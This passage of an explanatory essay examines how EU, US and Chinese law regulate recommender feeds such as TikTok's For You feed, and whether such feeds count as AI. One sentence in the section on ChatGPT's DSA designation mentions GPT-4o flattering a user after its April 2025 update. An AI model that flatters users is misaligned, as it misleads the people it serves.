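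Advance checks are difficult for models that keep learning. Under the Act, a high-risk system doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented in the initial assessment. This exemption might cover minute-by-minute updates to embeddings, but probably not the replacement of a ranker with one 70 times as large, as on Douyin.

The high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect TikTok's feed, which is not listed in Annex III. If Parliament's addition had been adopted, TikTok's high-risk duties would still not have begun.

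### Rankers and the rules for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Under guidelines the Commission published that July, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

A conventional ranker might meet the first condition. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, as long as the network uses each parameter about once per example, as RankMixer does. RankMixer has 1.1 billion parameters. If ByteDance trained it on one trillion records a day for two weeks, the total would be

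6 × (1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 9.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations,

just below the threshold. A third week of training would take it over. But RankMixer would still not be a general-purpose model, because it can only predict how people will react to videos. The guidelines likewise leave out models that can only transcribe speech or play chess, however much computation their training took.

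PLUM, which YouTube made from a Gemini model, is harder to classify. It could still write text after its continued pre-training, so at that stage it had at least some generality. Fine-tuning it to output video IDs may have removed much of that ability. The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, so PLUM would not be exempt merely because viewers cannot write to it.

The answer may not matter much for Google, since it already has duties as the provider of Gemini. It would matter more to a platform that adapted another company's language model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that platform becomes the provider of a new model if its own training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the changes it made.

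A platform that kept fine-tuning a borrowed model could become a provider without training one from scratch, if the adapted model were still general enough. PLUM's continued pre-training on 260 billion tokens, with about 900 million parameters active per token, took roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. If the original model's training took exactly 10<sup>23</sup>, the limit would be 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, about 24 times as much as the continued pre-training. But YouTube also trains PLUM on about 250 million new examples a day. If each example had 1,000 tokens, each day's training would add nearly as much computation as the continued pre-training, and the total would pass the limit in less than a month.

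Even then, viewers would gain little, because the rules for general-purpose models do not cover what a feed should maximise. Providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to the most powerful models, including risk evaluations and incident reports.

### The DSA's definition of a recommender system

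Article 3 of the DSA defines a recommender system as a fully or partially automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, or otherwise to determine its order or prominence. The definition doesn't mention learning, inference or AI. All seven kinds of feed compared earlier, from a newest-first feed to a deep ranker with online training, are recommender systems under the DSA if an online platform uses them.

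Article 27 requires platforms, except small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. The explanation must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. TikTok's published list of the actions it predicts is the sort of information the article calls for. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them easily.

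Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as interests or behaviour. TikTok users who turn personalisation off see videos popular in their area and around the world.

Profiling doesn't depend on AI. The handwritten formula that gave a post extra points for a hashtag the viewer had used is not AI, but it probably involves profiling because it evaluates the viewer's interests. A neural network that predicts a video's popularity with the public, without using data about the viewer, is AI but does not profile that viewer, so it could rank the feed of someone who has turned personalisation off.

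Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act impose the broadest duties on very large platforms. At least once a year, the platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and mental wellbeing, and must consider how their recommenders affect these risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which may include changing the recommender. Independent auditors check whether they comply, and the Commission can itself enforce these duties against TikTok and other very large platforms.

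### The case against the For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had broken both articles. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It alleges that TikTok neither assessed the risk adequately nor took effective measures against it.

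Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called their accusations against TikTok their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as videos of what someone eats in a day. They object to the repetition, which TikTok cannot address by removing individual videos.

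Investigators obtained internal records from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in system design. One official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission could focus its DSA case on what the feed showed people and what TikTok did about it, whereas proving that the feed was AI under the AI Act might have required evidence of how TikTok built it.

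The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not tailor their feeds to pass the tests. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how common these rabbit holes are. Masood and colleagues found that the main topics in a typical user's feed mostly changed from one day to the next, but this was an average, and a minority of users could still get the same sad videos every day.

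In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found weaknesses in TikTok's risk assessment for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to similar videos could harm wellbeing even if each video followed its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included dangerous challenges, interactions with other users and long hours on the app. It rated the whole category medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them.

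TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", which avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola notes that the assessment does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Removal figures cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion is meant to limit repetition among videos that TikTok permits, such as permitted videos about dieting.

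TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The company reportedly withheld its changes meant to limit repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of users. A control group is a good way to measure whether a safeguard works, but it leaves some people unprotected. This one included a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, though that does not establish that the feed caused his death.

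### Taking viewing time out of the feed

According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release, the Commission suggested that TikTok could rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

Removing viewing time would be the most drastic of these, because it could change which videos come first. Suppose TikTok's formula gives 1 point for a finish and 5 for a like. For one viewer, the ranker predicts an 80% chance of finishing a dieting video and a 2% chance of liking it, compared with 50% and 6% for a gardening video. The dieting video scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the gardening video scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the dieting video comes first. Without the points for finishing, the gardening video would come first,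 with 0.3 to the dieting video's 0.1.

Changing the formula might not be enough, though, because Douyin's rankers also take the user's past behaviour as input, and TikTok's probably do too. If a record of finished dieting videos raised the predicted chance that the viewer would like another, viewing time would still influence the feed. To remove that influence completely, TikTok would have to leave viewing time out of the inputs as well as the score.

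Likes are ambiguous too. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that people may like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, without wanting more of the same. That is a good reason to give more weight to explicit choices, such as pressing TikTok's "Not Interested" button, but the Commission found that the button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments.

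TikTok rejects the findings. It called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control, according to Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators.

The Commission has not yet made a final decision. If it confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Reuters reports that a fine could come in 2027. The Zentrum estimates the maximum fine at around €10 billion, which implies a turnover of about €167 billion. This estimate is uncertain because, as Martin notes, neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes its global revenue.

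The Zentrum criticises the slow pace of the case, which the Commission opened in February 2024. These are the Commission's fifth preliminary findings against TikTok. The DSA allows interim measures during an investigation if users face serious harm. A case can also end by agreement. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission closed the part about advertising transparency in December 2025 after TikTok made binding commitments.

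### Addictive design and the new proposals

Another set of preliminary findings, from February 2026, concerns the recommender and features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission says it believes that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night. It also considers TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. It suggested that TikTok phase out endless scrolling, introduce screen breaks, including at night, and change the recommender. TikTok called these findings "categorically false".

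The Commission has since proposed two laws that would go further. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Because of the word "solely", a ranker that gave 99% of the weight to engagement and 1% to the interests a child had selected might comply with the letter of the rule while showing almost the same videos.

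On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace an existing directive on unfair commercial practices. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Isola expects the Digital Fairness Act to require effective controls for switching off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

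In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes several of the proposals but objects that they leave too much work to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had pushed for stronger protections. The Commission's own case supports her objection, since the Commission found in February that TikTok's optional time-management tools did little to reduce use. A switch that people have to find and turn on may well have the same weakness.

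The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under the Commission's text, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Gaps and overlaps

The EU was able to regulate feeds without deciding whether they are AI because the DSA's duties depend on the kind of service and its size. This has an advantage over rules that depend on the definition of AI, since a platform cannot avoid its duties by replacing a trained ranker with a handwritten formula. But a recommender outside the DSA may have almost no specific duties under either law. The table applies the rules to several services:

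| Service | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's For You feed | AI system; mainly the Article 5 bans | All duties for very large platforms |
| Newest-first feed on a very large platform | Not an AI system | Same duties |
| Learned ranker on a medium-sized platform | AI system; mainly the Article 5 bans | Must explain its main parameters |
| Learned ranker at a film service with no user uploads | AI system; mainly the Article 5 bans | No duties for recommenders |
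| ChatGPT with web search | Rules for general-purpose models and chatbots | Duties of a very large search engine |

The film service falls outside the DSA's rules on recommenders because an online platform, in the legal sense, publishes material that its users provide. A company that licenses its whole catalogue doesn't do that, even if it uses the same kind of ranker and autoplay as YouTube. The Digital Fairness Act would partly close this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces would cover every trader with an online interface, while the DSA's ban applies only to platforms. The new ban would not require the film service to assess its recommender's risks every year.

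ChatGPT comes under both laws. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, because it can search the web and that function has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see the designation as confirmation that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. Under the DSA, OpenAI now has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of ChatGPT's search function, while the AI Act regulates the language model behind it.

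The two sets of duties can overlap, for instance if the model generates a false claim about an election while answering a search query. But the DSA duties that Vermeulen and Lemoine describe apply to the search function, so they may not cover a conversation in which ChatGPT flatters a user without searching the web, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update.

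## American and Chinese law: when the definition decides which rules apply

A broad definition of AI subjects more software to regulation when a law imposes duties, but exempts more software when a law removes them. In May 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, and their definition of AI was broad enough to include TikTok's feed. If the proposal had become law, platforms that usually call their feeds "the algorithm" would have had a reason to argue in court that the feeds were AI.

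### The proposed moratorium

Congress has passed no equivalent of the DSA or the AI Act, so most American rules on feeds and on AI come from the states. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. A large budget bill included a proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium's first version, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems".

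The committee defined AI using the American statutory definition from 2021, which covers any feed ranked by a trained model. It defined an AI system as any software or tool "that operates, in whole or in part, using artificial intelligence". Under that wording, the whole TikTok app is an AI system because part of it uses AI, so the moratorium could have applied to state rules on notifications and autoplay as well as ranking.

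The committee's definition of an automated decision system covered software based on machine learning, statistics, "data analytics" or AI, if it produced something like a score or a recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". "Data analytics" could include recommenders that may not be AI, such as a table of items that customers bought together. A feed based on machine learning already counted as an AI system, so it would not have helped a state much to object that choosing the next video is not the kind of decision legislators had in mind, which was probably closer to hiring or lending.

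The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. By then, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce and exempted those with criminal penalties. New York's law on children's feeds relies on civil penalties, so the exemption would not have covered it. The Senate's version would have withheld certain federal broadband funds from states that enforced their AI rules, instead of banning enforcement outright.

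### Whether laws on children's feeds would have survived

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts algorithmic feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Utah passed a law the same year that bans autoplay and infinite scroll for minors and limits algorithmic recommendations, but a federal judge blocked it that September. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) reviewed a sample of state laws for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The paper rates both feed laws as "possibly" voided by federal preemption because the plain meaning of the preemption text could cover them, though they did not seem to be the intended target. It rates laws that name AI directly, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, as "likely" voided.

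Other critics were more certain. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, concluded that recommendation systems "clearly qualify" as AI models and that states could no longer protect children from them. A coalition that included Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also listed bills on social media recommendation algorithms among those the text would block. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) pointed out that software for checking a user's age is an automated decision system too. Congressional Republicans would therefore have disabled child-safety laws that their own party had championed in the states.

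Supporters relied on the exceptions. The main one protected requirements under a "generally applicable law", provided that the law treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. New York could reasonably have argued that its law qualified, because it never mentions AI and covers a handwritten formula that ranks posts by a child's past activity just as it covers a neural network. But a court might have decided that a law about social media feeds is too specialised to be generally applicable.

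The memo's cleverer objection is that the definition covers nearly all modern software, leaving no comparable non-AI system for the law to treat the same way. This overstates the problem for feeds, because a short handwritten formula does a similar job to a ranker and is not AI under the American definition. However, if engineers chose the formula's points by analysing data, it might be an automated decision system. The broad definition could therefore have weakened state laws in two ways, by bringing more of them under the moratorium and by leaving fewer non-AI systems to support the exception.

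The drafting created another problem, because the committee joined its four conditions for an exception with "and". Read literally, this wording required a state law to meet all four, including having the primary purpose of making AI easier to deploy. A law against addictive feeds would not meet that condition. Judges often avoid readings that make an exception useless, but a platform's lawyers could have argued for the literal one.

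If the moratorium had covered only large language models, it would have suspended state laws on chatbots without affecting New York's feed law. But it would also have given platforms an incentive to replace their conventional rankers with language models, as YouTube has done for part of its retrieval, and then claim that states could no longer regulate their feeds.

### The compromise and the vote

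Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, opposed the Senate version because it threatened state laws protecting children and musicians. At the end of June she reached a deal with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Axios (2025) reported that the deal shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses.

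The exemption protected generally applicable laws, such as those on child online safety, only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* quotes this text. In that statement, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that laws on harmful algorithms necessarily regulate the automated decision systems behind them, and that companies would call any such law an undue burden. She also warned about pending lawsuits, including one in which families alleged that TikTok's "AI-powered algorithms" repeatedly showed a girl videos that promoted anorexia.

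In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the grammar. A comma separates the words about burden from the list of protected laws, which suggests that those words qualify the whole list. Their main example was Tennessee's law against imitating musicians' voices, which burdens almost only AI companies. Feed laws are at risk by the same reasoning, because nearly all the big platforms rank with trained models and would bear most of the burden.

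Cruz's office disagreed. It described the programme as optional in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, and promised that it would not affect a state's "tech-neutral" laws, including those on child safety. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argued that the new wording only spelled out an existing exemption. It expected the opposite abuse, with states stretching the exemption to regulate AI without calling it that.

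The critics' reading fits the text better, though perhaps not what its drafters intended. A promise about tech-neutral laws helps little if a company can sue over whether a law burdens AI disproportionately. Haykel's "possibly" still seems about right for New York's Act, and even an uncertain defence can delay enforcement for years.

The deal collapsed within days. Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to MeriTalk. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against removal, according to Inside Privacy. Opposition to pre-emption was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the deal had failed.

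### State laws that name what they regulate

The states could go on legislating, and some of their most important laws do not depend on what counts as AI. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, regulate "addictive feeds", which they define as feeds that select or rank other users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Both laws exempt search results and posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow, as long as the platform does not use other personal data to rank them.

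These definitions depend on the information used in the ranking, not the method. The earlier handwritten formula, which gives points for matching hashtags, therefore produces an addictive feed, while a neural network that ranks videos by their predicted popularity with the general public does not. Despite the word "addictive", a state does not have to prove that a particular feed is habit-forming.

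California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates a different kind of software, "frontier models", which it defines as models trained on broad data with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, originally used a different test, but the governor and legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It applies from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

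SB 53 also defines AI in terms close to the OECD's, and that definition covers TikTok's feed. This has no practical effect because the law's duties depend on the narrower term. The training-compute threshold is about 1,100 times the earlier rough estimate for RankMixer, Douyin's ranker, and a ranker of any size would fail the generality test.

The next table compares the three approaches:

| Software | Covered by the 2025 moratorium's definitions | "Addictive feed" in New York and California | "Frontier model" in California |
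|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | No | No | No |
| Handwritten formula using the viewer's past activity | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Learned popularity ranking without data on the viewer | Yes | No | No |
| TikTok's For You feed | Yes | Yes | No |
| The largest language models | Yes | No | Yes |

Specific terms require legislators to anticipate what they want to regulate. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night is not an addictive feed, because it does not rank other users' posts. The main duties in the frontier laws do not apply either if the chatbot's developer is too small or its model took too little computation to train. California and other states have therefore had to write separate laws for companion chatbots.

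Platforms have fought the feed laws in court. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, had already sued California over SB 976 when it welcomed the moratorium as protection for AI entrepreneurs. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of SB 976 stand but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The judges held that whether ranking a feed counts as speech depends on how each platform does it, so a trade group could not settle the question for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits two months later.

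New York's Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025.

### Pre-emption after the moratorium failed

Supporters of pre-emption soon tried other routes. The budget procedure used in 2025 needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but reviving pre-emption outside that procedure would probably need 60 votes (Center for American Progress, 2025). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a new attempt in November, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill.

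In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money. The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would leave child-safety laws alone. Because this exception depends on what a law is about, it protects feed laws better than one that depends on whether a law treats AI and other software alike. But it applied only to the proposal and did not bind the Justice Department's lawyers.

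An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against each federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not stop the states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

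In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes its target as laws on AI development. That is much narrower than the 2025 text. The draft would most directly affect laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York could argue that its feed law falls outside the bill because it regulates how platforms use software, not how anyone develops it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

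Some federal proposals deal with feeds and chatbots separately. Sen. Blackburn's office has published a draft bill with one title on chatbot developers' duty of care and another on children's online safety. By contrast, the Family Online Safety Institute's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (February 2026) criticized the national AI framework for not addressing algorithmic feeds, which state laws did. Such a framework would do the most harm if it overrode state rules on feeds without replacing them.

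Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None had settled the conflict with the states by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterms but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

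### How courts treat algorithmic ranking

American courts have mostly asked whether ranking is a platform's own speech. If it is, the First Amendment limits how far a state can regulate it. A related question concerns Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that generally bars courts from holding a platform liable as the publisher of material other people supply.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, still treated selecting and ordering posts under a platform's content standards as expression, like a newspaper editor's choices. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

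In her separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the constitutional answer might differ for an algorithm that shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She then asked, "And what about AI, which is rapidly evolving?", and gave the example of a language model that removes hateful posts. She introduced AI as a further topic even though her first example describes a ranking algorithm that learns from data. The label did not affect her legal reasoning, which in both examples depended on whether a person had made the expressive choice.

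About two months later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, applied *Moody* to a lawsuit by the mother of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on Nylah's For You page. The judges reasoned that if a platform's ranking is its own expression, a recommendation is the platform's own speech, and Section 230 protects it only from liability for other people's speech. They therefore allowed part of the lawsuit to continue. They noted that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

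The decision makes it harder for platforms to describe their ranking consistently. A company challenging a state law on feeds has good reason to argue that its ranking expresses editorial judgement, but to keep its immunity from lawsuits, it would do better to present the ranking as a neutral way of delivering other people's posts. Other courts have resisted the Third Circuit's reasoning. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that arranging other people's posts with an algorithm is part of publishing them, so Section 230 still applied.

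None of these decisions depended on whether the feed was AI. How the feed works may matter more. A ranker trained only on engagement fits the category that *Moody* left open better than one that also enforces content standards. TikTok's feed predicts reactions but also excludes videos that the company considers unsuitable. Judges will have to look at evidence about each system, as the Ninth Circuit suggested. They won't learn much from whether it is called "AI" or an "algorithm".

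### The 2026 trials over addictive design

Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps instead of particular posts. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, in Los Angeles, a young woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought over children's safety.

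The Los Angeles award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. Another case against Meta went to trial in August. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, put the possible damages at up to $1 trillion. In October a court began choosing jurors for a trial of Meta and Snap over features such as endless scrolling (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*).

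Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as "product design defects" and so avoided Section 230. The objection is stronger for ranking than for autoplay, because a ranker's effect on a viewer depends on which videos it selects, whereas one can fully describe autoplay without mentioning any video. If a case blames both, the appeal judges must separate them, which is difficult. The verdicts also do not settle the scientific dispute about adolescents, because each jury weighed the evidence in one case.

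The plaintiffs did not have to prove that any part of the apps was AI, but the companies might have wanted to prove it if the moratorium had passed. The House text counted civil liability among the requirements states could not impose on AI systems, and even the five-year version would have covered the 2026 trials. Meta could have argued that a negligence verdict against its feed was state regulation of AI. The plaintiff would have replied that negligence is generally applicable common law, which the compromise protected unless it placed an undue burden on AI. She might have won, but only after more litigation.

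### China's rules on algorithms

China regulated feeds before it regulated chatbots. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover five kinds of technology that provide information to users: generating and synthesising content, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and scheduling and decision-making. The scheduling category includes the software that assigns orders to delivery drivers. Because the rules also cover generating content, a program that writes text is an "algorithmic recommendation" technology in Chinese law, even if it doesn't recommend anything in the ordinary sense.

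Under China's 2022 rules, companies may not design algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend too much. They must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms, and let them turn off recommendations based on personal characteristics. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator's first list of 30 registered algorithms, published in August 2022, included Douyin's personalised recommendation algorithm.

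Some of these duties resemble those in the EU's DSA, but the Chinese rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values". This gives the government a say in what appears in feeds, even when users switch off personalisation.

China's interim rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. They apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public, and they add duties such as using lawful training data. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms under the 2022 rules, so a chatbot can appear in a register that officials designed with feeds in mind. This shows that a government can apply the same rules to feeds and chatbots where their risks overlap, and add separate rules for other risks, without first agreeing on what "AI" means.

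### TikTok's algorithm between two governments

China also controls the export of the technology behind feeds. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added "personalised information push services based on data analysis" to its list of restricted technologies. Companies need a licence to export a listed technology, and licensing it to a foreign company counts as exporting it. The same update added "AI interactive interface technology" as a separate item. China restricted both, but used the word "AI" for software that interacts with people and not for feeds.

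The American law that forced the sale, passed in April 2024, does not depend on the word "AI" either. It banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. It also barred continuing cooperation with ByteDance on "the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk that China could obtain Americans' data rather than the risk that it could manipulate the feed.

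ByteDance therefore needed China's permission to hand over the algorithm and could no longer help run it in the United States. After Trump postponed enforcement several times, the two governments settled on a licence. In September 2025 a senior official at the Chinese internet regulator said the arrangement included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property. In January 2026 the new joint venture took over, with Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX holding 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%.

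The venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Whether this ends ByteDance's influence depends partly on what the licence covers. If it covers only the architecture and code, the venture has to train the parameters from scratch. If the venture began with ByteDance's trained parameters, some patterns from ByteDance's training could remain after retraining.

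YouTube's experiment with PLUM gives a rough idea of how much a model's starting parameters matter after retraining. Once the engineers had trained the model on YouTube's own data, starting from Gemini's parameters made little difference to how well it predicted what people would watch. But the experiment measured accuracy, and a slight bias towards or against certain political videos might survive retraining without affecting accuracy much. Retraining also doesn't change the weights in the scoring formula or the handwritten rules, so anyone checking the American feed for foreign influence would have to inspect those separately.

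## The argument against equating AI with language models, and the replies

Legislators in Europe, China and several American states have regulated feeds without first settling whether feeds are AI. It may therefore seem harmless to use "AI" to mean only language models. The argument that it is harmful has four premises:

1. Language models are only one part of AI, and learned recommenders are another.
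2. People judge what a discussion or a law covers by the words its authors use.
3. If people take "AI" to mean language models, discussions of AI leave out feeds and other systems that are already in wide use.
4. The risks of those systems, and the rules for them, then get too little attention.

The evidence gets thinner from one premise to the next. For feeds in particular, the claim about attention is doubtful.

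### Language models as one part of AI

Both the definitions compared earlier and the range of AI research support the first premise. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025), an essay for the Washington think tank Brookings, uses data from Papers with Code, a website that recorded the best results on standard tests of AI models. The data covered more than 20,000 tasks in fields such as medical diagnosis, robotics and game-playing, as well as language. Kerry and Mishra write that most systems for self-driving cars or medical imaging use specialised models, even though engineers train them by the same basic methods as language models.

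Kerry and Mishra conclude that governments should treat AI as several technologies. A model that predicts how proteins fold poses different risks from one that writes text, and inspectors have to test it differently. A country that plans only for language models may also neglect robotics and scientific models, and would be vulnerable if enthusiasm for language models faded. They also point out that bias, misinformation and copyright disputes were problems long before language models.

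A count of tasks shows what researchers test, which may be very different from what people use. Companies such as ByteDance test their rankers mainly on private records, so a public collection of tests is likely to under-represent feeds. Kerry and Mishra's examples come mostly from medicine, industry and science. These examples support the general claim that AI includes many kinds of systems, but the case for including feeds depends on the definitions.

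Kerry and Mishra also report a trend that could eventually make the premise false. In a McKinsey survey, the gap between the share of companies using any AI and the share using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. They explain that generative tools are taking over tasks such as classification and personalisation that once needed separate models. PLUM, the language model that finds candidate videos for YouTube, fits this trend. If language models replaced every other kind of learned system, equating them with AI would leave nothing out. But the rankers documented at Douyin and X are still not language models.

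### Whether people take the scope from the word

People may plausibly judge what a discussion covers by the words it uses, but there is little direct evidence for this. The surveys described earlier show that people most often associate "AI" with chatbots, and the experiments on terminology show that a name can affect trust. Neither kind of study included a question about what people expected a discussion or a law to cover.

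Researchers could test this by showing one group an invitation to a school meeting about "AI and children", and another group the same invitation with "AI, including the software that chooses videos". Each group would then say which of ten products it expected the meeting to cover. If far fewer people in the first group named TikTok, that would support the premise.

Context often makes the meaning clear. Someone who reads that "AI chooses the videos you see" will not think of a chatbot. Legal texts also define their terms, though the definitions can surprise people who read only the title.

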